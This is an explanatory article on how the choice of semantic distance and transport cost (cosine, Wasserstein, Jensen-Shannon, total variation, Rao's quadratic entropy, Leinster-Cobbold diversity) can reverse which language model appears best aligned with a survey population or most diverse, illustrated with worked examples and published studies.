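# How the choice of semantic distance affects measures of alignment and diversity in AI

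## What is a semantic distance, and which AI evaluations depend on one?

A semantic distance is a rule that assigns a number to how much two texts differ in meaning. Researchers who evaluate language models (the systems behind chatbots) need such a rule when they compare whole sets of answers. They may want to know whether a model's opinions are distributed like those of a country's population, or whether it keeps giving the same answer in different words. For free text, they usually have a separate model turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and use the geometric distance between two embeddings as the semantic distance.

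The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked the public how high a priority more federal spending on education should be if the aim is a better life for future generations. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives the answers as 53.8% for "a top priority", 34.0% for "important, but not a top priority", 8.2% for "a lower priority" and 3.9% for "should not be done". In the example below, the public's shares are rounded, and two models answer the question 100 times each. The models' answers are invented.

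| Answer | Public | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A top priority | 54 | 34 | 34 |
| Important, but not a top priority | 34 | 54 | 34 |
| A lower priority | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Should not be done | 4 | 4 | 24 |

Both models have 20 out of 100 answers in the wrong place, so they tie if only the number of misplaced answers matters. Most people would call Model A closer to the public, because its misplaced answers are one step from where they belong, while Model B's are at the far end of the scale. Calling it closer assumes something about how far apart the options are. Judging which model is more varied can require a similar assumption. Both used all four options, so they tie on the number of distinct answers, and someone has to decide how much variety an answer at the far end adds.

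The dataset Jo used gives Pew's ordered answer options positions from 1 to 4, but free-text answers have no such positions. Jo also tested a small model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read" (of 100 people, 49 said magazines and 43 newspapers). The *Family Feud* dataset doesn't specify how far magazines are from newspapers, so Jo switched to a score that ignores distance between answers. That score still requires grouping answers by meaning, since "umbrella", "Umbrella" and "parasol" are different strings. Before any extra training, none of the model's answers matched a human answer on about 30% of the questions. A stricter or looser definition of "the same answer" could change that figure.

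### Embeddings and how models learn them

OpenAI's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*, describes an embedding as a list of numbers whose distance from another list measures how related the two texts are. OpenAI's smaller embedding model produces 1,536 numbers per text, and its larger one produces 3,072. *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's method, which starts with a language model that computes one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). The system averages those vectors, then applies a final linear step to bring the result to the desired length.

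The numbers become useful through contrastive learning, which *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls the dominant recipe for modern sentence embeddings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, give the standard form. Each training example has an anchor text, one "positive" text that belongs with it, and some "negative" texts that don't. Write s⁺ for the similarity between the anchor and the positive, sᵢ⁻ for its similarity to negative number i, and τ for a constant called the temperature. Training then adjusts the model to make this quantity small:

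loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ⁻/τ) ) ]

With τ at 0.1 and a single negative, similarities of 0.8 for the positive and 0.6 for the negative give a loss of about 0.13. If the negative's similarity drops to 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.002. Training reduces this loss, so it pulls positives towards the anchor and pushes negatives away. Similarities of 0.5 and 0.3 also give a loss of about 0.13, because only the gap between them matters. A similarity of 0.8 therefore has no fixed meaning by itself.

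Which texts the model learns to treat as close depends on who chose the training pairs, and how. The same survey distinguishes pairs that are similar (paraphrases, duplicate questions) from pairs that are relevant to each other (a question and a passage that answers it). Training sets mix the two. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) describes methods that need no human labels, including some that use neighbouring chunks of one document as a positive pair.

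The large commercial training recipes rely heavily on relevance. Lee and colleagues first trained on paired titles and passages from billions of web pages, then on triples of a query, a correct target and a "hard negative", a text that resembles the target but doesn't answer the query. In *Qwen3 Embedding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba had a language model write about 150 million training pairs covering search, classification, translation and similarity, then selected about 12 million of the better ones for a second round of training.

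This suits a search engine, because someone who looks up education spending wants both pages that argue for it and pages that argue against it. An evaluator who wants to know whether two answers agree is using the same numbers for a different purpose.

### Cosine similarity, with numbers

The usual way to compare two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products sum to 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way, have a cosine of 1 although one is twice as long. Semantic distance is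 often defined as 1 minus the cosine, which is 0.04 for the first pair.

Straight-line (Euclidean) distance depends on vector length, so it can disagree with cosine similarity on raw vectors. In *Word Embedding for Social Sciences*, Matsui and Ferrara (2022) compared the two measures on 1.5 million random word pairs from an older Google model and found a correlation of only −0.357. After they scaled every vector to length 1, the correlation was −0.991.

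The reason is a short piece of algebra. For vectors u and v, the squared distance is |u|² + |v|² − 2u·v. If both have length 1, the first two terms are each 1 and the last product is the cosine, so

squared distance = 2 − 2 × cosine.

Scaling each vector in the first pair above to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The entries differ by 0.2 each, so the squared straight-line distance is 0.08, which equals 2 − 2 × 0.96, where 0.96 is the cosine. For vectors of length 1, a higher cosine always means a shorter distance, so the two measures put any list of pairs in the same order. Matsui and Ferrara warn that the two are not always compatible even after scaling. This warning applies to the size of the values, since at a cosine of 0.99, 1 minus the cosine is 0.01, while the straight-line distance is 0.14.

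*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) notes that modern embedding models are built for cosine similarity and that several of them output vectors of length 1. OpenAI's models do this, and the company's guide recommends cosine similarity, adding that the choice of distance function "typically doesn't matter much".

That advice is sound for search, which needs only a ranking, but less safe for averaging distances over a set. Suppose one set of three answers contains two identical ones and a third at a cosine of 0.5 from both. A second set has three answers at a cosine of 0.7 from one another. By 1 minus cosine, the average distance is 0.33 in the first set and 0.30 in the second, so the first looks more varied. By Euclidean distance, the averages are 0.67 and 0.77, so the second looks more varied, even though both distances rank the individual pairs in the same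 order.

### From one answer to a distribution of answers

Many benchmarks score one answer at a time against a key. The target for the Pew question is instead a set of shares, so the evaluator has to estimate the model's shares too, by asking the question many times or by reading the probability the model gives to each option letter. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) warns against treating these methods as equivalent to each other or to asking the model for percentages.

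Comparing averages is easier but loses a lot of information. With the four options coded 1 to 4, the public's mean answer on education spending is 1.62. If 38 of a model's 100 answers were "top priority" and 62 were "important", their mean would also be 1.62, but none would be either of the two options below "important", which 12% of people chose.

Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, began comparing distributions of answers because people disagree and much of the standard training doesn't account for that. Training on human ratings tends to fit a model to an average preference and treat the variation around it as noise. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) criticized this and described three things a pluralistic model could do instead. It could present the whole range of reasonable answers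 (Overton pluralism), faithfully take on a given perspective when asked (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as a given population does (distributional pluralism). The paper urged researchers to compare distributions instead of average responses.

They also had early evidence that alignment training made the last of these worse. They compared models before and after such training with the answers of people in several countries. The distance from American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Nearly every comparison went the same way. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where it was unclear whether the two versions were the same model before and after alignment training. These models are now old. The score was also the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores how close the options are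 to one another, so reordering Pew's four options would not change it.

Work of this kind has since become a field. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works that were public by mid-October 2026. Of these, 29 stated both a pluralistic aim and a real human population to check it against. The most common aim among those 29 was matching a distribution. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists OpinionQA, which includes the education question, and GlobalOpinionQA, which covers many countries, as widely used survey benchmarks for this aim.

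Matching a population's answers is not always desirable. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model which copies a population also copies its harmful opinions in proportion, and that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Where the public agrees, a model whose answers vary little is correct. A good overall match can also hide poor matches for individual groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model that swaps the two rates still matches the overall shares perfectly.

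### Where the distance enters the score

When an evaluation tests how closely a model matches a population, the distance determines how much each mismatch counts. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a model's distribution from 100 queries and compares it with that of survey respondents using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest possible total, over all ways of turning one distribution into the other, of the probability moved times the distance it travels. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the Wasserstein distance, the Jensen-Shannon distance and an equal mix of the two. In that paper, annotation sorts open-ended answers into the survey's options before scoring, so part of the judgment about meaning happens during sorting.

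Other evaluations use similarity to place or group free text. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) places written survey answers on a rating scale by comparing each answer's embedding with the embeddings of anchor statements, which represent points on the scale. These comparisons rely on small differences, because cosine similarities within one subject typically vary by only 0.05 to 0.10, even when the texts express opposite sentiments.

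To measure how much of the range of opinion a model covers, an evaluator has to group texts by the view they express. Wu and Bodhwani define coverage as the share of human-supported views that appear in the model's output, and validity as the share of views in the output that people support. Calculating either share requires a rule for when two texts express the same view. Without one, an evaluator could count five wordings of one opinion as five opinions.

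Diversity scores compare the texts in a set with one another, without reference to a human population. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) collects 21 such measures and notes that they can give substantially different scores on the same data. The most common is mean pairwise distance, the average distance over all pairs in the set. Another is the Vendi Score, which can be interpreted as an effective number of distinct items. These formulas can measure any kind of diversity that the embedding captures. For example, a hundred answers that take the same position in different registers would look varied with an embedding of style but identical with one that tracked only position.

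Two answers about education spending can differ in wording, length, tone, topic and stance, but the distance between them is a single number. Interpreting any of these scores therefore requires knowing which differences between answers affect the distance.

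## How does the cost of moving between answers decide which model matches a population best?

In the education example, Model A looked better than Model B only because its misplaced answers were closer to where they belonged. The Wasserstein distance measures this closeness, but someone first has to decide how far apart the answers are. Changing those distances can change which model matches the population better, even if the answers stay the same.

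### Transport plans and cost matrices

Suppose a question has n possible answers. The population gives answer i with probability pᵢ, and the model gives answer j with probability qⱼ. A cost matrix lists a price cᵢⱼ for moving one unit of probability from answer i to answer j, with a price of 0 for staying put. A transport plan lists the amounts πᵢⱼ that actually move. The plan must start from the population's distribution and end at the model's, so the amounts leaving each answer i add up to pᵢ, and the amounts arriving at each answer j add up to qⱼ. Many plans do this. The Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest one:

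W = min over π of Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ

Finding the cheapest plan usually takes a computer, but there is a shortcut for ordered options that lie one step apart, which *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* uses on a ten-point scale. Write F(k) for the share of the population that chose one of the first k options, and G(k) for the same share of the model's answers. Then

W = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(n−1) − G(n−1)|

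Each term is the amount of probability that has to cross the gap between option k and option k + 1. In the education example, the public's running totals are 0.54, 0.88 and 0.96. Model A's are 0.34, 0.88 and 0.96, which gives a distance of 0.20. Model B's are 0.34, 0.68 and 0.76, which gives 0.60, because its misplaced probability has to move three options to match the public's answers.

The total variation distance is the special case in which every move costs 1, whether it goes to the next option or to the far end of the scale. Whatever probability the two distributions have in common can stay where it is, and the rest has to move. The cheapest total is therefore half the sum of the differences:

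TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

This is 0.20 for both models in the education example, so they tie. A yes-or-no question allows only one kind of move, between yes and no, so total variation and the Wasserstein distance with a step of 1 are always equal, and the choice of cost can matter only when there are three or more options.

### A population split into two camps

The next example uses a question with four options and a population in which most people feel strongly. The numbers and the two new models, again called A and B, are invented.

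| Answer | Population | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Support | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Oppose | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Strongly oppose | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Model A makes most people moderate. Model B keeps the strong feelings but moves 30% of people from strong opposition to strong support.

B is closer by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between shares. All four of A's shares are off by 0.3, so its distance is 0.6. Only two of B's shares are off by 0.3, so its distance is 0.3.

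A is closer to the population by the Wasserstein distance with steps of 1. The population's running totals are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and A's are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6. B's running totals are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so all three gaps are 0.3 and the distance is 0.9.

For a third cost, imagine a measure of text similarity that responds more to the word "strongly" than to the difference between "support" and "oppose". It might produce this cost matrix:

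| | Strongly support | Support | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Support | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Oppose | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Strongly oppose | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Turning the population into model A means moving 0.3 from each strong option to its moderate neighbour at a cost of 0.2 per unit, for a total of 0.12. Turning it into model B means moving 0.3 from one strong option to the other at a cost of 0.1 per unit, for a total of 0.03. B is again closer, this time by a factor of four.

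A's error consists of two short moves, each of 30% of people, and B's is one long move of 30%. A therefore matches the population better if the long move costs more than the two short ones together. The long move costs 1 and the short pair 2 under total variation, 3 and 2 on the equal-step scale, and 0.1 and 0.4 under the text-based cost. So A matches better on the equal-step scale, where moving 30% of people to the opposite camp is the worse error. B matches better under the other two costs, where making people moderate is worse.

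Both verdicts are calculated correctly, but they suit different purposes. Someone forecasting a referendum would want model A, because half of its answers are in favour, the same share as in the population, compared with 80% of B's. Someone studying how strongly people hold their views would want model B, because 80% of its answers are "strongly" options, which also matches the population, compared with 20% of A's.

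### The Jensen-Shannon distance

The Jensen-Shannon distance uses no cost matrix. It compares each distribution with the average of the two. Write mᵢ for the average of pᵢ and qᵢ, and measure how far the population is from that average with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(P, M) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

The Jensen-Shannon distance does the same for the model, averages the two results and takes the square root:

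JS = √( ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M) )

The Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Some researchers report its square, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. In the four-option example, the distance is 0.53 for A and 0.32 for B, so B is closer. The divergences are 0.28 and 0.10, which gives the same order, but a reader who confused the two measures would badly misjudge the size of the gap.

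Jensen-Shannon distance treats all options as equally far apart but gives extra weight to rare ones. In the education example, it is 0.18 for Model A and 0.27 for Model B, so it breaks the tie in favor of Model A, as most people would. It does so because "should not be done" was a rare answer, not because of where that answer falls on the scale. Only 4% of the public chose it, and going from 4% to 24% is a larger proportional change than going from 34% to 54%.

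### What survey evaluations use

The two best-known survey benchmarks use different distances. For OpinionQA, published in 2023, Santurkar and colleagues gave each answer option a numerical position and used the Wasserstein distance. For GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance. To compute the OpinionQA alignment score, Santurkar and colleagues divide each question's distance by the largest possible distance, subtract the result from 1 and average over questions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* calls this score the standard metric in the field. With four options one step apart, the largest possible distance is 3, so model A in the two-camps example would score 0.8 and model B 0.7.

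Later researchers have taken both approaches, or switched between them according to the type of question. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined reward models, which score candidate answers while a language model is being trained, and used the Wasserstein distance for ordered options and the Jensen-Shannon distance for unordered ones. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) used the Wasserstein distance for ordered questions in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and total variation for unordered ones. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) used a Wasserstein distance for all 84 of the American polling questions it selected, whose options were either binary or on an agreement scale.

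Switching measures by question type is sensible, but it affects the average. Dividing the Wasserstein distance by its maximum means no two answers are more than 1 apart, so the result can't exceed the total variation distance between the same two distributions. An unordered question will therefore tend to show a larger mismatch than an ordered one where the model has misplaced just as many answers. Williams and colleagues had only 18 unordered questions out of 193, so this can't have affected their results much, but it could matter a good deal in a survey with an even mix of the two types.

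Averaging two distances has a similar problem. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* reports an equal mix in which the Jensen-Shannon values are larger than the Wasserstein ones and, for open-ended answers, contribute about two-thirds of the total. In the two-camps example, the equal mix is 0.36 for A and 0.31 for B, so B is the closer match, as it is under Jensen-Shannon alone.

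The choice of distance can also affect how researchers adjust a model. Jo tried to bring a small model closer to OpinionQA's human answers by changing its temperature, a setting that makes its probabilities more even or more concentrated. Jo chose the temperature that minimized the average Wasserstein distance, which fell from 0.22 to 0.17. Minimizing total variation instead might have led to a different temperature.

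### Is the choice arbitrary?

Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, argue that nobody can say which of the many distances between distributions suits opinion data without first stating what properties the distance should have. The Wasserstein distance needs a meaningful distance between answers, but they point out that the options of a multiple-choice question are often just separate categories. They add that deciding which value counts as a large mismatch is subjective.

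*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* estimates that only about 40% of OpinionQA's questions have clearly ordered options. One question asks what is better for a woman who wants to reach a top executive position: having children early in her career, waiting until she is well established, or not having children at all. The dataset codes these as 1, 2 and 3. If people answered "early", a model that answers "not at all" is therefore penalized twice as much as one that answers "wait", for no obvious reason. When an option such as "no difference" falls between two opposed answers, the dataset codes it as 1.5, halfway between them, which is more reasonable but still a judgment.

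Many survey questions do come with a scale. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* uses a World Values Survey question about how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 to 10. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% answered 10. The Polish model Bielik, asked to answer as such a man, put 90% of its answers on 5. The Wasserstein distance, divided by its maximum, was 0.365. If the model had put that 90% on 9 instead, most people would say it was closer to the men who answered 10, but a distance that ignores order wouldn't reflect this. The paper grants that the Wasserstein distance isn't "uniquely correct" and that other metrics would lead to other conclusions about which models are biased.

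The reply seems right for ordered scales. In the two-camps example, the order of the options is enough to show that Model A is closer, however wide the steps between them are. If the options lie on a line in the stated order, the long move covers both short moves plus the gap in the middle, so it is always longer than the two combined.

The order of the answers doesn't always decide which model matches best, though. Suppose that on the education question, one model moves 10% of people from "a top priority" to "important, but not a top priority", while another moves 8% from "a lower priority" to "should not be done". Pew's scale gives the order of the options, and the dataset puts equal steps between them. With equal steps, the distances are 0.10 and 0.08, so the second model matches better. But going from a lower priority to outright rejection could reasonably count as a bigger change than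 going from a top priority to an important one. If it counts double, the second model's distance becomes 0.16 and the first model matches better.

Hong and colleagues propose replacing the distance with a statistical test. They pool the human and model answers, repeatedly shuffle them into two groups of the original sizes, and check how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. If that almost never happens, they reject the idea that both sets came from one distribution. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model, on 498 contentious OpinionQA questions, prompting it to answer as a member of various demographic groups. For every group, the test rejected a match on at least 75% of the questions.

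This gives a principled threshold, but the test still requires choosing a measure of how much two groups differ. Hong and colleagues used a statistic modelled on Pearson's chi-squared, which ignores the order of the answers, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which depends on order because it takes the largest gap between the running totals. In the two-camps example, with 100 answers on each side, the chi-squared-style statistic is 72 for model A and 26 for model B, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is 0.3 for both. All four values are large enough to reject a match, which is correct because neither model reproduces the population. But an evaluator who has to pick one of the models would still need a distance.

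### Published results that depend on the metric

Some of these reversals occur in real data. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tested three small models on 158 gender-related OpinionQA questions in several formats. When the models answered in their own words, Mistral was closest to the public by the Wasserstein distance (0.249, against 0.272 for Llama), but Llama was closest by the Jensen-Shannon distance (0.475, against 0.508 for Mistral). The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either comparison, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the reversal.

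The transport cost may not be the whole explanation. The study excluded refusals from the Wasserstein distance but included them in the Jensen-Shannon distance. About 5% of Mistral's open-ended answers were categorized as "refused", compared with under 2% of Llama's, a difference that would count against Mistral only under the Jensen-Shannon distance. When the same models instead rated their agreement with statements, both distances ranked them in the same order: Gemma, Llama, Mistral.

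Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, found a reversal between two measures that both ignore order. They asked six language models to reproduce the results of a survey of 20 practitioners at security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. They scored each model with the Jensen-Shannon divergence and with the chi-square divergence, which squares each difference in shares and divides it by the human share:

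χ² = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

Giarimpampa and colleagues found that alignment was consistently higher under Jensen-Shannon and that chi-square gave a "markedly different ranking" of the models. The higher scores mean little because the two divergences were converted into scores by different formulas (1 minus the divergence, and 1/(1 + χ²)). The change in ranking is more informative. The researchers explain that the models roughly reproduced the overall shape of the human answers but gave too much probability to rare options, which chi-square penalizes heavily.

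In the education example, Models A and B score 0.97 and 0.93 under the Jensen-Shannon formula, so both look excellent. Under the chi-square formula they score 0.84 and 0.48, and nearly all of B's loss comes from the one option that 4% of the public chose. In a survey of 20 people, one respondent is 5% of the sample, so a model's chi-square score can depend on whether a single person chose an unusual answer.

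*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories and reported that the models represent religious opinion poorly. For two of the models, a clear drop on religion appears only when the metric counts the distance between answer options. On the Wasserstein-based score, which counts it, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 94.6% on non-religious questions to 89.9% on religious ones, and GPT-4o mini fell from 95.2% to 90.2%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the shares, both ignore the order of the options, and lower values mean a closer match. On religious questions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.004 lower for GPT-4o mini and 0.018 lower for Gemini, while the Hellinger distance was 0.008 higher for GPT-4o mini and 0.019 lower for Gemini. The drop could be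 real, since a model might misplace no more answers on religion than on other topics but misplace them further. It could also come from the way the religious questions' options were numbered.

Shankar and colleagues also found that prompting in a local language helped, but the size of the improvement depended on the measure. With prompts in Sinhala, the Jensen-Shannon score of Google's Gemma 3 on Sri Lankan opinion improved from 0.47 to 0.32, while the Hellinger distance fell only from 0.49 to 0.47.

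Other findings depend less on the choice of distance. Gong and colleagues compared two ways of predicting a poll with GPT-4o mini, asking it to role-play a respondent 20 times and asking it once for the percentages. Across 1,680 combinations of question and demographic group, asking for percentages gave a smaller Wasserstein distance in 77% of cases and a more accurate average answer in 73%. Its spread of answers was also much closer to the human one. The averages and the spread therefore support the same conclusion without the Wasserstein distance. Elle likewise found that alignment depended more on which reward model was tested than on which demographic group it was compared with, both on ordered questions scored by the Wasserstein distance and on unordered ones scored by Jensen-Shannon.

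All of these distances compare answers one question at a time, so no choice of transport cost can show whether a model captures how a person's answers go together. Williams and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned on Reddit posts from particular groups with a model that was only prompted to imitate each group. The fine-tuned model was closer to most groups' answers question by question. They then checked whether questions whose answers rise and fall together across human groups also do so across simulated groups. The prompted model did better on this test, with a correlation of 0.16 against 0.09. Both were poor, given that two random halves of the human data agreed at 0.999.

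### Transport between free texts

So far the answers have come from a fixed list. An evaluator with free-text answers can sort them into survey options or place them on a survey scale, but can also compute transport directly between the texts. The evaluator then treats each text as a separate answer and derives the cost matrix from the texts' embeddings.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, did this with professional biographies. They were studying what happens to gender bias when a small language model trains repeatedly on text it generated, and wanted to know how far the generated biographies had strayed from human ones. With n human texts and m generated ones, each human text carries a weight of 1/n and each generated text a weight of 1/m. Write xᵢ and yⱼ for their embeddings. The cost of moving from one text to another is the squared straight-line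 distance, and the plan has to minimize

Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ |xᵢ − yⱼ|² + ε Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ (log πᵢⱼ − 1)

where the amounts leaving each human text add up to 1/n and those arriving at each generated text add up to 1/m. They report the square root of the result. The first sum is the transport cost from before. The second, weighted by a small constant ε, favours plans that spread each text's weight over several partners. This makes the calculation faster and more stable, at the price of a plan that isn't quite the cheapest. For embeddings of length 1, the cost is simply double the usual semantic distance.

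For example, suppose we compare two human biographies with two generated ones. The first human biography has a cost of 0.1 to the first generated one and 0.5 to the second, and the second human biography has costs of 0.4 and 0.2. Without the ε term, the lowest-cost plan pairs first with first and second with second, for an average cost of 0.15. The opposite pairing would average 0.45.

Proskurina and colleagues gave the model the opening words of real biographies and had it write the rest at several temperatures. The continuations were closest to the human ones at the moderate temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, and further away at 1.2. For their main experiments, they generated text at 0.9 from 30-token openings, as the best compromise between similarity to human writing and variety of vocabulary. Similarity as measured by the embedding therefore helped determine what the model was later trained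 on.

A critic of OpinionQA can look up the position of each option and object to it. Costs from an embedding are much harder to challenge, because comparing 1,000 human texts with 1,000 generated ones takes a million costs, and nobody chose any of them individually. If the embedding put strong support and strong opposition close together, as the invented text-based cost did, a model could place 30% of a population in the opposite camp and the distance would barely rise.

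## How does the distance decide which set of answers is more diverse?

A diversity score depends on the distance between every pair of answers in a set, and replacing one reasonable distance measure with another can reverse which of two sets scores as more diverse.

Suppose two models each answer a question about a proposed policy four times. The first model's answers, set X, are two for the policy and two against, all in nearly the same words. The second model's answers, set Y, are all for the policy, but each is worded differently. An evaluator who studies opinions would want X to score higher on diversity, because Y contains only one opinion, while an evaluator worried about repetitive prose would want Y to score higher.

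Suppose an embedding gives a cosine of 1 to answers on the same side in X, 0.9 to answers on opposite sides, and 0.8 to any two answers in Y. If distance is 1 minus cosine, the distances are 0, 0.1 and 0.2. These numbers are invented, but a gap of only 0.1 between opposite sides is plausible, given the narrow range that *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* reported within one subject.

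### Averaging the distances

For n answers, the formula for mean pairwise distance is

MPD = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs with i < j

Each set has six pairs. In X, the four pairs that cross sides are 0.1 apart and the other two are 0 apart, so the mean is 4 × 0.1 / 6 = 0.067. In Y, every pair is 0.2 apart, so the mean is 0.2 and Y looks three times as diverse. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) scores language models this way on marketing tasks, with ten answers per prompt, and interprets a higher score as a broader set of ideas, which would make the four paraphrases in Y the broader set.

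Rao (1980), in *Diversity and Dissimilarity Coefficients*, gave a more general version, which ecologists call quadratic entropy. It is the average difference between two individuals drawn at random from a population. If pᵢ is the share of answer i, then

Q = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Drawing two answers with replacement from four equally weighted ones gives 16 possible draws, four of which repeat the same answer. In X, 8 of the 16 draws pair opposite sides, so Q = 8 × 0.1 / 16 = 0.05. In Y, 12 draws pair different answers, so Q = 12 × 0.2 / 16 = 0.15. For n equally weighted answers, Q is always (n − 1)/n times the mean pairwise distance, so Q and the mean pairwise distance rank sets of equal size in the same order.

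Rao chose the difference function first and wrote that the choice depends on the practical problem. If any two different answers count as 1 apart, Q becomes 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ², the chance that two random draws differ. In the earlier example of a population split into two camps, the shares were 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 for the population and 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 for Model A. With this distance, both get 0.66. If the distance is instead the number of steps between options, the population gets 1.46 and Model A gets 0.86, because most of Model A's answers are in the two middle options, which are only one step apart.

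Rao also uses d to define a distance between two populations, which is the average difference between a member of one and a member of the other, minus the mean of the two populations' own Q values. *Creativity Benchmark* compares pairs of models using only the average difference between their answers, without subtracting the models' own Q values, so the result includes some of each model's own variety. Two copies of one model whose answers typically differ by 0.2 would be about 0.2 apart by this measure and 0 apart by Rao's formula.

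Changing d can therefore change which model looks closest to a population as well as which looks most diverse. In the two-camps example with equal steps, Rao's distance from the population is 0.18 for Model A and 0.27 for Model B, so Model A is closer. If all options are equally far apart, the distances are 0.18 and 0.09, so Model B is closer. The transport costs produced the same reversal.

### Leinster and Cobbold's similarity matrix

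Ecologists faced this problem because most of their standard diversity indices use only the number of species and how common each one is. These indices count a community of six barnacle species as just as diverse as one of six very different species. *Measuring diversity* (Leinster and Cobbold, 2012) adds a matrix Z, which the user has to supply, where Zᵢⱼ runs from 0 if species i and j are totally dissimilar to 1 if they are identical.

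The calculation starts with how ordinary each species is, meaning its average similarity to an individual drawn at random:

(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

A community is diverse if its members are not very ordinary on average. Leinster and Cobbold take a generalized average, which depends on a parameter q, and turn it upside down:

D = ( Σᵢ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q − 1) )^(1/(1 − q))

At q = 0, rare species count almost as much as common ones, and their influence shrinks as q grows. The formula is undefined at q = 1 and at infinity, where its limits are used instead. At q = 2, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − Q), where Q is Rao's entropy with distances of 1 − Z.

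In set X, every answer has an ordinariness of (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.95, so the diversity is 1/0.95 = 1.05. In set Y, every answer has an ordinariness of (1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 0.85, so the diversity is 1/0.85 = 1.18. The choice of q makes no difference here because the answers within each set are all equally ordinary. Both results are effective numbers, so a score of 2 would mean that a set is as diverse as two equally frequent, completely dissimilar answers.

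One benefit of accounting for similarity is that the score depends less on where someone draws the line between categories. In an example from Leinster and Cobbold, three unrelated species make up 10%, 30% and 60% of a community. Suppose researchers then find that the largest species is really two, each making up 30%. If the index treats these two as unrelated, the diversity at infinite q rises from 1.67 to 3.33. If it gives them a similarity of 0.9, the diversity is only 1.75. An evaluator who counts two wordings of one opinion as two opinions overstates diversity in the same way as the index that ignores similarity.

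The matrix can also change which community is more diverse. Leinster and Cobbold used data on butterflies from the canopy and the understorey of an Ecuadorian rainforest. When they treated all species as unrelated, the canopy was at least as diverse as the understorey at practically every q. When they set the similarity of species in the same genus to 0.5, the understorey was more diverse for every q above about 1, because most of the canopy butterflies belonged to one genus. They admit that 0.5 was arbitrary, but argue that leaving similarity out amounts to setting it to 0, which is a stronger assumption and usually a worse one.

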